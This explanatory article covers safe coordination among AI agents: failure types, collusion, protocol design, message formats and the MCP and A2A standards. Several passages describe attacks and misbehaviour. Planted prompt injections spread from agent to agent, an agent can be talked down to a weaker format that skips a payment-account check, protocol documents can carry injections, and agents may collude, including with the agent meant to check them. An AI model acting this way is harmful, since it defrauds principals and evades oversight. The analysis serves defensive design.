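# Protocols and standards for safe coordination among AI agents

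## Why agents need shared rules, and how coordination goes wrong

Coordination protocols for AI agents are rules that let separate AI systems exchange messages, divide up work and rely on one another's answers. An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by repeatedly planning a step, acting through tools such as a web browser or a payment service, and observing the result. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which reads and writes ordinary language. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, do not count a system without this loop as an agent. They also caution that words such as "plan", "negotiate" and "collude" describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, and do not imply human-like understanding or intent.

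An agent acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. A traveller who tells an assistant to find a cheap flight is a principal, and so is the airline whose agent sells the seat. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when they can affect what each other does or knows, even if they never exchange messages. Reid and colleagues count a shared file as a connection, and by the same reasoning, two shops' pricing agents that read each other's public prices form a multi-agent system.

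A protocol specifies which messages agents may send, in what form and order, and what each message does. A simple protocol for hiring a courier might have four messages: request, offer, acceptance and refusal. An acceptance may only follow an offer, and it creates an obligation to pay, which a request does not. A protocol becomes a standard when somebody publishes it for many parties to adopt. Two standards that matter for agents are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent find another and give it a task.

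AI agents can already write to one another in plain English. Why they also need shared rules depends a good deal on whom they work for.

### One principal, then several

Very large groups of agents already work together within a single organisation. In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a open question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once and reached the answer about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages. Spread evenly over 10,000 agents, that is about 270 each, or about three an hour.

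Agents could communicate within their own group. OpenAI's researchers gave some groups the versions of the problem that called for a proof and others the versions that called for a disproof. Later, they used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and added these to new prompts. When a team of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents from other work to Navier–Stokes and gave them that result.

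All of this was easier because there was one principal. Every agent ran on OpenAI's model and worked towards OpenAI's goal, under OpenAI's monitoring. Nobody had to establish whom an agent worked for, or whether a helpful-looking message was a competitor's attempt to deceive it. OpenAI could also redirect or stop any agent.

Most of that is lost when agents act for different principals, even if they communicate in fluent English. A buyer's agent and a supplier's agent both need the deal to happen, but their interests conflict on price. Neither side can inspect the other's model, instructions or logs. The agents may also interpret the same word differently. Reid and colleagues give the example of a field labelled "deadline", which one firm might read as the day goods leave the warehouse and another as the day they arrive. Each agent then acts correctly on its own reading, and no error message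 appears. Mistakes are also harder to undo. Once an agent has committed money or handed over data to another organisation, its principal cannot reverse the step alone and has to rely on the other side's goodwill, a contract or a court, all of which work at human speed.

It is less clear how much of this traffic exists today. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that as of mid-2026 even firms with several agents rarely connected them by design. The main exception was coding tools that start extra "worker" agents for sub-tasks. Agents that deal with other companies often still deal with humans. Pactum's agents, for example, negotiate with human suppliers on behalf of the retailer Walmart. These findings come from a modest number of conversations, and the field is changing fast. Still, they explain why much of the evidence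 on how agents of different principals fail together comes from simulations, small experiments and older pricing software.

### How coordination fails

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts these failures by whether the agents' goals align and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to coordinate their actions. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. When the two models shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The experiment shows that conventions that are safe on their own can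 be dangerous when combined. However, it was small, used old models, and was designed to produce a clash, so its figures don't indicate how often such clashes occur.

Miscoordination is also the failure that a protocol handles best. If agents share a goal and can communicate, one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, since the leader has no reason to lie and the others have no reason to deviate. The agents must still recognize that there is something to announce and have time to announce it. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as models improve.

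They do not expect the same of conflict, a term they use broadly for any case where agents with different but overlapping goals end up with an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. This includes war, but also everyday problems such as restaurant bookings. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, let its user choose later, and cancel the rest. This is convenient for one diner, but if every assistant does it, the restaurants look full while tables stand empty, and most diners are worse off than if no assistant had done it. Clearer messages would not help, because the assistants already understand one another and the booking system, but requiring a deposit might.

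Collusion is cooperation that people did not want. In 2017 German petrol stations began to adopt software that set prices automatically from data such as past prices, the weather and competitors' prices. Hammond and colleagues report a study which found that adoption raised margins over the wholesale price by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% in markets with any competition. They read this as strong evidence that the programs had adapted their pricing to collude. However, the collusion was inferred from margins, nobody observed an agreement, and the software was far simpler than a modern agent. Here too, greater capability may make the problem worse, because an agent that is better at finding profitable strategies may discover collusion. Hammond and colleagues also include cases outside markets, such as an agent that cooperates with the agent its developers assigned to check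 it.

A further danger does not depend on anybody's goals. Errors and attacks can spread from agent to agent, and Hammond and colleagues treat this as one of several conditions that make the other failures likelier. In one of their tests a language model rewrote 100 news articles again and again, each time in a different style. Before the rewriting, a model could answer about 96% of factual questions on the articles correctly. By the eighth rewrite it could answer fewer than 60%. If the loss was even, each step destroyed only about 6% of what the previous one had left, little enough for any single rewrite to pass as competent. (The prompts asked for changes such as a humorous tone, which invites some loss. An agent that passes on an order number has less excuse.)

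An attacker can use the same route on purpose. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but obeys as an instruction, such as a line in a web page that tells it to forward its user's files. Hammond and colleagues describe experiments in which the planted text also told each agent to pass it on, so each agent that obeyed became a new source of the attack.

### North and south

Everyone involved would like to avoid miscoordination and conflict. Collusion is harder for a protocol designer to deal with because the agents involved get the result they want. In a hypothetical city, the single message "You take the north, I take the south" would be enough for two agents to collude.

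Two agents at the same courier firm each direct a van for a two-hour shift. When both vans serve the whole city, a parcel takes 20 minutes on average, most of it driving, so each van delivers 6. One agent then proposes dividing the city between the vans, and the other accepts. With shorter distances to drive, a parcel takes 12 minutes on average and each van delivers 10, so together they deliver 20 parcels per shift instead of 12.

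Across town, two competing shops sell the same water filter, which costs each of them 6 to supply. While both sell everywhere, competition holds the price at 8, and 100 households buy one each week. Then one shop's agent sends the other's agent the same message, and it accepts. Each shop now has half the city to itself and charges 12, and total sales fall to 70 a week. The shops' joint weekly profit rises from 200 (100 sales at a margin of 2) to 420 (70 sales at a margin of 6). The 70 remaining buyers pay 280 more in total. The other 30 households go without, and they lose another 60 if the most they would have paid is spread evenly between 8 and 12. Buyers therefore lose 340 a week while the shops gain 220, a net loss of 120.

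The two messages consist of the same words, so any filter that looks only at the message must pass both or block both. If it passes both, buyers lose 340 a week; if it blocks both, the city loses 8 parcels a shift. Even the best language model could not tell the cases apart from the text, because they differ in whether the two agents answer to one principal or to rivals, whether people rely on competition in that setting, and what happens to everyone else afterwards. A message can carry reliable information about the principals if the protocol provides for it, but the effect on prices only appears later.

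Some coordination is both useful and harmful. Suppose the vans belong to rival courier firms. Dividing the city still saves driving, but it also leaves each household with a single courier, who can now raise the fee. Human managers have done something similar. In 2025 the European Commission fined the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo a combined €329 million for a cartel in which, among other things, they divided up geographic markets, as Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) note in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*. They call the difficulty of separating useful coordination from harmful coordination the boundary problem. Aggressive monitoring punishes the useful kind, and weak monitoring misses the harmful kind. In a new application, there may also be no record of what honest competition would have looked like. We knew the competitive price in the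 invented city was 8, but a regulator seldom has such a figure.

Some definitions of collusion are based on harm. Hammond and colleagues note that the word has no agreed meaning but generally refers to secretive cooperation between parties "at the expense of" others. By this test the shops are guilty whatever their marketplace's rules are, which is useful because existing law may not yet cover collusion between AI systems. But ordinary business often harms outsiders too. If the two vans' cooperation makes them so efficient that a third courier closes down, that courier has been harmed, yet hardly anyone would call it collusion. Requiring secrecy does not fix the definition, because a pricing program that reads and posts public prices involves no secrecy.

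Collusion can instead be defined by the rules. The glossary of Reid and colleagues defines algorithmic collusion as coordinated behaviour, among agents of different principals, that their shared framework prohibits. An operator can apply this definition using its terms of use and logs, and developers can know in advance what is prohibited. But the test is only as good as the rules. If the terms never mention territories, the shops at 12 are doing nothing wrong under this definition, and if the shops wrote the terms themselves, they could run a perfect cartel without breaking them. An overly broad rule against dividing territory would also condemn two rival couriers who divided the routes between them and cut their fees.

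Idowu and colleagues define collusion as a coordinated departure from rules or norms, made to gain an advantage at others' expense. Under this definition, the efficient vans are not colluding. But the definition is hard to apply where no rule covers the conduct, unless "norms" is read very broadly. A small amendment helps. Collusion is cooperation among agents that harms others and that the rules of the setting forbid *or are meant to prevent*. The shops are then colluding in any marketplace that exists to give buyers a choice, even if no rule mentions north and south. People will still disagree about what a given set of rules is for, which seems the right question to argue about.

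The amended wording also leaves out the aim of gaining an advantage, which Idowu and colleagues include in theirs. The omission is sensible because Hammond and colleagues doubt whether any intent can be ascribed to a simple trading program. Collusion can also happen without messages. Lawyers and economists call it explicit when the parties communicate and tacit when they reach the same result by observing and responding to one another's actions. One shop might cut its advertising in the north, see its rival do the same in the south, and keep to that split. This distinction is less clear for AI agents, since two agents that run on the same underlying model may favour the same split because of their shared training, without exchanging messages or responding to each other's actions.

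### Making an action impossible, or making it costly

To stop the shops, the marketplace can use a built-in constraint, which makes a forbidden action impossible (researchers call this regimentation). For instance, the software that connects the sellers' agents might accept only a product, a quantity and a price, so that no agent can send a sentence about the north. Or the marketplace can use an enforced rule, which agents can break, and back it with monitoring and penalties. Agents may then write what they like, but the terms forbid sellers to divide territories, and the operator checks where each shop sells and fines those that break the rule.

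Other papers draw a similar division in different terms, though the match is only rough. Reid and colleagues separate what principals promise by contract from the technical systems their agents share, such as message formats and identity checks. Idowu and colleagues separate measures built into a market's design beforehand from sanctions applied afterwards. A sealed-bid auction, for example, is a design measure, but it only makes a cartel harder to sustain, because a member can undercut the others without their noticing at once.

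A built-in constraint operates as fast as the agents do, and nobody has to detect a violation or work out which agent was to blame. But it acts on the form of a message, so if the courier firm's agents use the same software as the shops' agents, it blocks their useful sentence too, and the city is back to 12 parcels. It also blocks only a particular action, so agents may still reach the same result another way. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents without a direct channel may coordinate through the timing or order of their actions, or through slight correlations in what they produce. The shops could divide the city in the same way by watching each other's sales.

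Whoever enforces a rule can consider everything the message leaves out, including who the principals are and what happened to the price. But enforcement works only if the operator catches offenders and the penalty is large enough. Idowu and colleagues describe the purpose of a sanction as making the expected payoff of collusion lower than that of compliance. In the invented example, each shop gains 110 a week from the bargain, and households pay 12 until the operator detects it. If the operator has a one-in-ten chance of detecting the bargain each week, the fine must exceed 1,100 for the bargain to lose money on average. With a one-in-a-hundred chance, it must exceed 11,000. These figures assume that the operator fines the right party and that whoever controls the agent responds to the threat of a fine.

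The right tool depends largely on whether software can recognise the forbidden action from its form. A payment above a fixed limit is easy to recognise, so there is little reason to allow it first and punish it later. Dividing a city is harder to recognise. The marketplace might allow free text between agents of the same principal, but only products, quantities and prices between agents of rivals. The courier firm would then get its 20 parcels, and the shops could not send their message. But this rule would also stop rival couriers from sharing out routes in a way that lowered everybody's fees, and it would work only if the marketplace could reliably tell whom each agent was acting for.

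## Message formats and shared meaning

Agents can misread each other's messages even when they use the same format. In a marketplace where every message gives a product, a quantity and a price, one agent may send "12" as the quantity and another may ship 12 filters or 12 boxes of filters. Two agents need to share at least four things for a message to be of much use. The first is a syntax, so that the receiver can tell which part of the message is the quantity. The second is a vocabulary, so that "12" counts the same units for both. The third is an understanding of what act a message performs, because "500 filters at 6 each" could be a question, an offer or the record of a finished sale. The fourth is an order of replies, so that both know what may follow an offer and what silence means.

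Current protocols handle syntax well. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, compared 18 protocols for AI agents and found most of them increasingly mature at carrying messages and fixing their structure, but weak at settling what the messages mean. Their example is the instruction "Book a flight to Springfield". A human travel agent asks which Springfield. The protocols deliver the sentence intact, but none of their built-in steps makes the receiver ask. (A language model may ask anyway, but then the safeguard is the model's habit and not the protocol.)

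### Hiring by announcement and bid

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) defines the message types and the order of replies for one common purpose, finding an agent to do a task. Smith tested it on a simulated network of computers that tracked vehicle traffic over a wide area. Some computers had sensors but little processing power, others had processing power but no sensors, and no central computer assigned the work. Under the protocol, a computer with a task acts as its manager, and the computer that takes it on acts as the contractor. A contractor can split its task and contract out the parts to other computers.

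Suppose a courier firm used the protocol. At 10:00 the dispatch agent announces to every van's agent that a box of vaccine needs to go from a pharmacy to a clinic. Smith's announcement has four main slots. The first holds the conditions for bidding, in this case that the van has a refrigerator. The second holds a brief description of the job, so that each agent can rank it against others. The third lists what a bid must contain, in this case the number of minutes until the box would reach the clinic. The fourth holds the deadline for bids, 10:05.

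Van 1 bids 30 minutes and Van 2 bids 40. Van 3 has no refrigerator, so it does not bid. At 10:05 the dispatch agent awards the job to Van 1 and sends it the details it needs to begin. Van 1 sends an interim report when it collects the box and a final report when it hands the box over at 10:35. If the clinic cancels before then, the dispatch agent can send a termination message, which also ends any subcontracts.

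Bids are binding, and a van may have several open at once. If a second dispatcher announces a similar job at 10:00 and Van 1 bids 30 minutes on that too, it may win both. It then does the jobs in the order the awards arrived, so the second box reaches its clinic at 11:05, although Van 2 could have delivered it by 10:45. Smith accepted this drawback because letting bidders refuse awards would add at least one message to every transaction, and limiting them to one open bid would leave computers idle while they waited for an answer.

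If no van bids, the dispatch agent cannot tell whether every van is busy or none has a refrigerator. It should wait in the first case, and relax the condition or look elsewhere in the second. Smith therefore let managers ask for short replies explaining why a computer had not bid: it was busy, it was ineligible, or it had ranked other tasks higher ("low ranking").

The protocol defines the slots in a message but not the vocabulary that fills them. Smith left that vocabulary to the user and admitted that choosing it was difficult. Every van must already know, for example, whether a cool box counts as a refrigerator and whether the 30 minutes include parking. Smith's computers also worked on one shared problem, so none had a reason to promise 30 minutes and take 60, whereas a rival firm's van might have one.

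### Beliefs that nobody could check

In the early 1990s, researchers began to build general-purpose languages for communication between agents. KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, labelled each message with an act, such as telling or asking, and kept that label separate from the content. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, ratified its Agent Communication Language, FIPA-ACL, in 2000. According to *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025), FIPA-ACL offered a richer set of acts than KQML, including request, agree and refuse, and defined whole conversations built from these acts, such as the contract net.

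KQML lacked a formal definition of its acts. FIPA supplied one based on the sender's beliefs, desires and intentions. Roughly, an agent may "inform" another that something is true only if it believes so itself and does not believe that the other already knows.

This rule works poorly between agents that don't know each other. Suppose a supplier's agent informs a shop's agent that the filters shipped today, when they did not. Whether the supplier's agent broke the rule depends on whether it believed they had shipped, and the shop has no way to find out. Even access to the agent's program might not help, since it is far from obvious which of its stored numbers would count as a belief. The rule also forbids some honest messages. An order confirmation repeats what both sides already know, so under a strict reading no agent may send one as an "inform".

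Nine researchers, including Munindar Singh, who had been raising this objection since 1998, set out their views in *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2013). They disagreed about a good deal, but all accepted that FIPA's definitions do not suit open systems, in which independent parties build the agents. They also accepted that the meaning of a message in such systems must rest on social facts instead of mental ones.

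Their main candidate was the commitment, written C(debtor, creditor, condition, result). When a supplier offers filters to a shop, the offer creates C(supplier, shop, payment, delivery), meaning that the supplier owes the shop delivery if the shop pays. Once the shop pays, the supplier owes delivery unconditionally, and it discharges the commitment by delivering. Anyone with a record of the messages, the payment and the delivery can check these steps without looking inside either program. Insincerity is no longer a problem for the definition, because a supplier that never meant to deliver has still made the commitment.

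Two of the nine, Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis, doubted that commitments alone could carry the whole meaning of messages. Amit Chopra pointed out that, because of timing, a customer's record can imply that the merchant owes it goods while the merchant's record implies that it does not. This can happen if the merchant withdraws its offer just as the customer pays, so that the two messages cross. The customer has then seen an offer followed by its own payment, and the merchant has seen an offer followed by its own withdrawal, so they reach opposite results even though both apply the same definition correctly. A rule that a withdrawal takes effect only when the customer acknowledges it would decide the case, but it would require one more message.

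### Two meanings of "delivery"

The word "delivery" in C(supplier, shop, payment, delivery) can also be read in two ways, like the "deadline" field in the example from Reid and colleagues.

Suppose the shop's agent and the supplier's agent use the same schema, a fixed list of the fields a message must contain and the values each may take. An order must state an item, a whole number for the quantity, a price, and a delivery date written as year, month and day. The shop's agent orders 500 water filters for 3,000, with delivery on 10 December and 5% off the price for each day of delay. The supplier's agent accepts. Every field is present and every value has the right form, so the software on both sides treats the message as valid.

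The supplier ships the filters on 10 December, which its agent counts as delivery, and they reach the shop on the 13th. The shop deducts 15%, or 450, and the supplier demands the full 3,000. The supplier's log records the commitment as discharged, while the shop's log records it as broken. Public commitments make the dispute easier to describe but can't resolve it, because the two sides are checking for different events.

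A better schema would name an event that both agents can observe, such as the carrier's scan at the shop's address before 17:00 local time. Human traders similarly use Incoterms, published three-letter terms that fix, among other things, the point at which a seller has delivered. Asking for confirmation can also help if the question avoids the ambiguous word. If the shop's agent asks "Delivery on 10 December, correct?", the other agent will say yes even if it means something different by "delivery", but asking "So we can sell them on the 11th?" will reveal the difference.

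FIPA anticipated this difficulty and gave its messages a field to name the vocabulary, or ontology, they used. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) argues that this field was only a label, because FIPA gave agents with different vocabularies no procedure for reconciling them. The Agentcities experiments support this objection, since agents that complied with the standards still needed side agreements before they could work together (*From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, 2025).

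That was one reason FIPA's standards won little commercial use, though accounts differ on which mattered most. *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* blames the labour of managing ontologies and wordy message encodings, which confined the language largely to academic and defence projects. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* points to a poor fit with the architecture of the web, which bridging software hid but did not fix. *Fetch.ai* (2025) argues that too many early platforms were academic tools built without regard for how software developers worked. These judgements were made in hindsight, and the last comes from a firm with its own agent platform to promote. Still, all three accounts agree that the standards were demanding for developers. The work of writing and maintaining a shared vocabulary probably did more damage than the dispute over beliefs, which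 programmers could ignore.

### What free text and fixed forms cost

Large language models seemed to remove the work of building ontologies by hand. Two agents that both read English can discuss filters without one, and they can raise a problem no designer foresaw, such as a broken lift at the delivery address.

Writing messages in English brings back the ambiguity that fixed formats reduce, and it can obscure which act a message performs, such as an offer or a request. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) observes that FIPA messages labelled their act explicitly, whereas an agent's reading of free text depends on its initial prompt, and the same prompt can produce different responses. One agent may read "We could do 500 at 6" as an offer, and another may read it as small talk. Free text also gives an attacker more places to hide an instruction. It is more expensive to process too, because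 a large model has to read and write every message, while a few lines of ordinary code could handle a fixed format.

Fixed formats can also cause failures. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a system in which a model must begin by listing the agents it wants to recruit in an exact format. With a fairly small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, format errors made up 22% of the failures on one set of test questions and more than half on two others. In those cases, the system never reached an answer. The researchers had picked out an outlier, and stronger models make fewer of these errors, so the figures are worse than is typical.

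Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, describe the choice of message format as a conflict among three aims. Communication should be versatile (able to carry many kinds of message), efficient (cheap to run) and portable (easy for many developers to support). Banking interfaces with fixed fields are efficient and portable but can carry only banking messages. Free text is versatile and needs little programming but is expensive to run. Their protocol, Agora, addresses this conflict by letting agents use different formats for different occasions.

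### Agora: negotiate once, then reuse

Agents that use Agora begin in natural language. If they repeat the same exchange often, they negotiate a fixed format and record it in a "protocol document", a plain-text description of the messages and what they mean. Each agent may then have its model write a small program, called a routine, to handle those messages. A hash, which is a short code computed from the document's text, identifies the document. The sender includes the hash in its message, along with an address where the receiver can fetch the document. The agents return to natural language if a routine fails or an exchange is a one-off.

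In the first demonstration, one agent managed bookings for guided tours of London and another supplied weather forecasts. The tour agent first asked for the forecast in an English sentence. After a few rounds of negotiation, the two agreed that a request would contain a location and a date, and that a reply would contain the temperature in degrees Celsius, the precipitation in millimetres, and one of four conditions: sunny, cloudy, rainy or snowy. Each agent then wrote its own routine to handle these messages, and the exchange no longer used the models.

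Negotiating the format and writing the routines cost $0.043, while one exchange in natural language cost $0.020 on average, so the format saved money by the third use. In a larger demonstration, 85 assistants sent 1,000 requests to 15 service agents, such as a taxi firm and a restaurant. The run cost $36.23 with natural language alone and $7.67 with Agora. Natural language still accounted for 54% of the spending with Agora, while checking whether an existing format would do took 22% and negotiation only 6%.

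These figures reflect 2024 prices and models such as GPT-4o. The comparison measured cost, and some of the services were mock-ups. The saving depends on repetition, since an assistant looked for an existing format only after three exchanges with the same service and negotiated a new one only after five. A network in which the same agents rarely interact more than once would save much less.

The agreed weather format also illustrates the "delivery" problem. It defines temperature as the predicted temperature "for that day", but a day has a high, a low and an average. One agent could send the average while the other uses it as the high, and every message would be valid. The format's four weather conditions also leave out fog. The hash proves that both agents hold identical documents, but not that they interpret them the same way. Each agent wrote its own routine from the document, so any difference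 in interpretation would have gone into the code, where no model would look at it again. Two years later, Yuan and colleagues still found that few protocols check understanding.

### English as the common format

On 10 December 2025, Ecma International, a standards body in Geneva, published five standards and a technical report for the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), in which agents communicate mainly in ordinary language (Ecma International, 2025). The project's members came from IBM, Red Hat, Cisco, ServiceNow, and Purdue and Indiana universities, among others, according to the AI Alliance (2025).

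The core standard, Ecma International's *Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (2025), uses a simple message format. Each message has a format (such as text, structured data or a location), a subformat (such as the language) and content, and further parts can follow. Agents may exchange structured data, but every conforming agent must accept English text. An optional label marks "control" messages, which agents use to ask about one another's policies or negotiate settings. The standard does not require a field that identifies a message as an offer or a question, for example, so only the wording distinguishes them.

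In return, each side can store information however it likes. One agent may record an address as two fields and another as one, and neither has to change its software when the other does. Ecma International's slide set *Natural Language Interaction Protocol* (2026) also shows how conversation can correct a mistake. An agent tells a registry that it is "idempotent", meaning that repeating a request has no further effect, which is useful when a sender wants to retry a payment request that may have been lost. The registry's model misreads this and records the opposite. The registry then asks the agent to confirm the record, the agent corrects it, and the registry changes the entry.

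The repair works because the registry reports its interpretation, which exposes the error. But this example comes from a slide, and the core standard's mandatory exchanges include no such check, so a developer can leave it out and still conform. The other modern protocols are similar. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* groups NLIP with MCP and A2A, whose messages the next section covers, as standards that define the message envelope and leave the meaning of the contents to the agents.

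### How often communication fails

Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 annotated traces (step-by-step records) from seven multi-agent frameworks, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) reports that experts derived 14 types of failure from such traces, and that a language model then applied the labels on a larger scale. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in a set of just over 200 traces, 42% of failures were classed as poor specification of the task or roles, 37% as "inter-agent misalignment" and 21% as weak checking of results.

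Better messages could prevent only some of the failures counted in the 37%. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same labels to runs of its own agents and put inter-agent misalignment at 32.3%. The largest part, 13.2 points, came from agents whose actions contradicted their own reasoning, which can happen to an agent working alone. Failure to ask for clarification accounted for 6.8 points, ignoring another agent's input for 1.9 and withholding information for 0.8. These last three are the failures most closely tied to communication, and they made up about 9.5 points in this one system.

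Agents can also understand each other and still go wrong together. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 debates in which several models discussed a question for more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. They found a failure to recover from errors in 94.9% of the debates and a faulty consensus in 83.4%. The first figure is high almost by definition, since a group that ends with a wrong answer has failed to recover. Their comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. At least one error also occurred in 91.2% of the successful debates. However, a wrong framing of the question persisted through the discussion in only 8% of them, compared with 60% of the failed debates.

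The same study found that raising the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Giving agents a way to look up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. This suggests that message formats could help by requiring each claim to include its source and each final answer to include any unresolved objection, so that a correct minority view stays on record. Pitre and colleagues recommend preserving minority views and checking evidence before agents finish, but they did not test a message format that does this.

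Software that checks formats will miss most of these errors. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that about 75% of the failures in its tests were silent, meaning the agents produced plausible but unusable output with no error signal. All of these studies tested agents that were trying to solve the same task, so they measure only honest confusion. They don't show how often agents acting for different principals would misunderstand each other or pretend to. Many of the agents also ran on models well behind the best of late 2026.

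### Talking an agent down to a weaker format

If agents can choose their format, one of them can press for a format that suits it better. Internet security has a long history of downgrade attacks, in which an attacker gets two computers to fall back on older, weaker encryption that both still support. Marro and colleagues do not discuss a similar attack on agents, but Agora's rules allow it.

Suppose a shop's agent normally asks for invoices in a strict format with three fields: order number, amount, and an account that must match one on file. The supplier's agent rejects the format, as Agora allows any receiver to do. The shop's agent then falls back on natural language, which Agora also allows, and receives a paragraph containing the invoice and a remark that payments now go to a new account. The account check doesn't run because it is part of the routine for the strict format. Nobody has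 forged a message or broken a rule. The supplier's agent may have rejected the format simply because it lacks the software, even if an attacker who has taken over the agent writes the paragraph.

Pressure to cut costs can have the same effect without any attacker. Two agents instructed to save money might agree on a format that drops the confirmation step, because confirmations are almost always redundant. This would save money immediately and cause no visible loss until an order went wrong.

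The protocol documents can themselves carry prompt injections. An agent may fetch a document from a stranger, have its model read it, and run the code the model writes from it, so an injection could put malicious code into software that keeps running. The hash guards against later changes to the text but does not make the text safe. Agora's 2024 specification also uses SHA-1, and in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. In principle, someone could prepare a harmless document for inspection and a harmful one with the same hash.

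A principal can limit all this by setting minimum requirements for message formats. Its agent might discuss opening hours in any format but accept payment details only in formats from an approved list, and end the transaction if the other agent rejects those formats instead of switching to English. Both agents can also sign a record of every format each offered, so that their records won't match if a third party tampers with the negotiation. NLIP requires an agent to accept English, but the agent can reply in English that it takes invoices only as structured data. The operator would also have to prevent control messages from changing security settings, or an agent might agree to weaken them during a negotiation.

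A shop that sets a minimum standard for message formats will lose suppliers whose agents can't meet it. It also needs someone who can read the formats on its approved list. Reid and colleagues list communication that drifts beyond human legibility among the dangers of multi-agent systems, and a format that agents tune for efficiency could easily drift that way. In 1980, Smith let two computers, a manager and its contractor, switch to a private language to keep messages short. This did no harm among computers with one owner, but an auditor checking messages between firms would want a dictionary of the language.

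## Finding another agent and handing it a task

Before a shop's agent can arrange a delivery, someone has to connect it to the shop's stock records and to the agents of several carriers. Without a standard, programmers write a separate connector for each pairing of an agent with a tool. Four agents that each use six tools need 4 × 6 = 24 connectors, and N agents and M tools need up to N × M. With a standard, each agent and each tool needs only one piece of software that follows it, for a total of N + M, or 10 in this example. Adding a seventh tool then requires one new piece of software instead of four.

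The same arithmetic applies between agents. Ten shops and ten carriers form 100 pairs, but only 20 parties have to adopt a standard. The standard saves them from building a separate connection for each pair, though they can still disagree about what "delivery" means.

### Tools and other agents

MCP is the standard for tools. Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, released it in November 2024. Agents reach a database or an email service through a program called an MCP server, which sends each agent that connects a list of what it offers. According to *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), the list can contain tools (functions the agent can run, such as a stock check), resources (data it can read) and prompts (reusable instruction templates).

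Saboo and Overholt (2026), in *Developer's Guide to AI Agent Protocols*, illustrate the difference between MCP and A2A with an agent that manages a restaurant kitchen. The agent uses MCP to read the inventory database, look up recipes and email suppliers. Other agents, which other teams may have built, have today's wholesale price of salmon and the suppliers' delivery times, so the kitchen agent asks them through A2A.

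Unlike a stock check, which returns a number within moments, a supplier's agent may take an hour, ask a question back or refuse. A2A, which Google published in April 2025, allows for all three. Version 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) summarizes the protocol as four objects: the Agent Card, which describes an agent; the message, one turn in a conversation; the task, a unit of work with its own identifier; and the artifact, which the task produces.

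A carrier's Agent Card might look like this in simplified form:

```
{
  "name": "Slot booking agent",
  "description": "Books delivery slots for parcels and pallets.",
  "provider": "Example Carrier",
  "version": "2.1",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    { "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0",
      "url": "(address for requests)" }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": false, "pushNotifications": true },
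  "defaultInputModes": ["text", "structured data"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["structured data"],
  "skills": [
    { "id": "book-slot",
      "name": "Book a delivery slot",
      "description": "Finds and reserves a two-hour slot.",
      "tags": ["delivery", "pallets"],
      "examples": ["Two pallets to Mill Lane on Friday"] }
  ],
  "securitySchemes": "OAuth 2.0 login"
}
```

The full standard has 14 fields, of which 8 are required. The optional ones include the provider's name and the login method. The list of interfaces gives the ways the agent accepts requests, in order of preference, and a client uses the first one its software supports.

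### Booking a delivery slot

Suppose the shop wants two pallets of water filters on Friday 11 December. Its agent knows the carrier's domain name, so it fetches the card from the path that A2A prescribes for every domain. It finds the booking skill, logs in and sends a message. Each part of a message holds text, a file, a link to a file or structured data. Here one part contains the text "Two pallets to Mill Lane on Friday" and another contains the address and the weight.

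For a simple question, such as whether the carrier serves Mill Lane, the carrier's agent could reply with a single message. A booking takes longer, so it creates a task and returns the task's identifier. From then on the shop's agent follows the task through its states:

| State | What it would mean here |
|---|---|
| Submitted | The carrier's agent has acknowledged the request |
| Working | It is looking for a van |
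| Input required | It needs to know whether the shop has a loading dock |
| Authentication required | It needs a further login before it can go on |
| Completed | It has booked a slot |
| Failed | The carrier's booking system broke down |
| Canceled | The shop's agent withdrew the request in time |
| Rejected | The carrier doesn't take pallets |

(A ninth value, "unspecified", covers a task whose state is unknown.)

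The carrier's agent finds a van, but it has no lift for lowering pallets to the ground. The agent sets the task to "input required" and attaches the question about the loading dock. The shop's agent replies, using the same task identifier, that there is no dock. The task returns to "working", and the carrier's agent finds a van with a lift that can come between 14:00 and 16:00. It records the slot, the price and a booking number in an artifact and sets the task to "completed".

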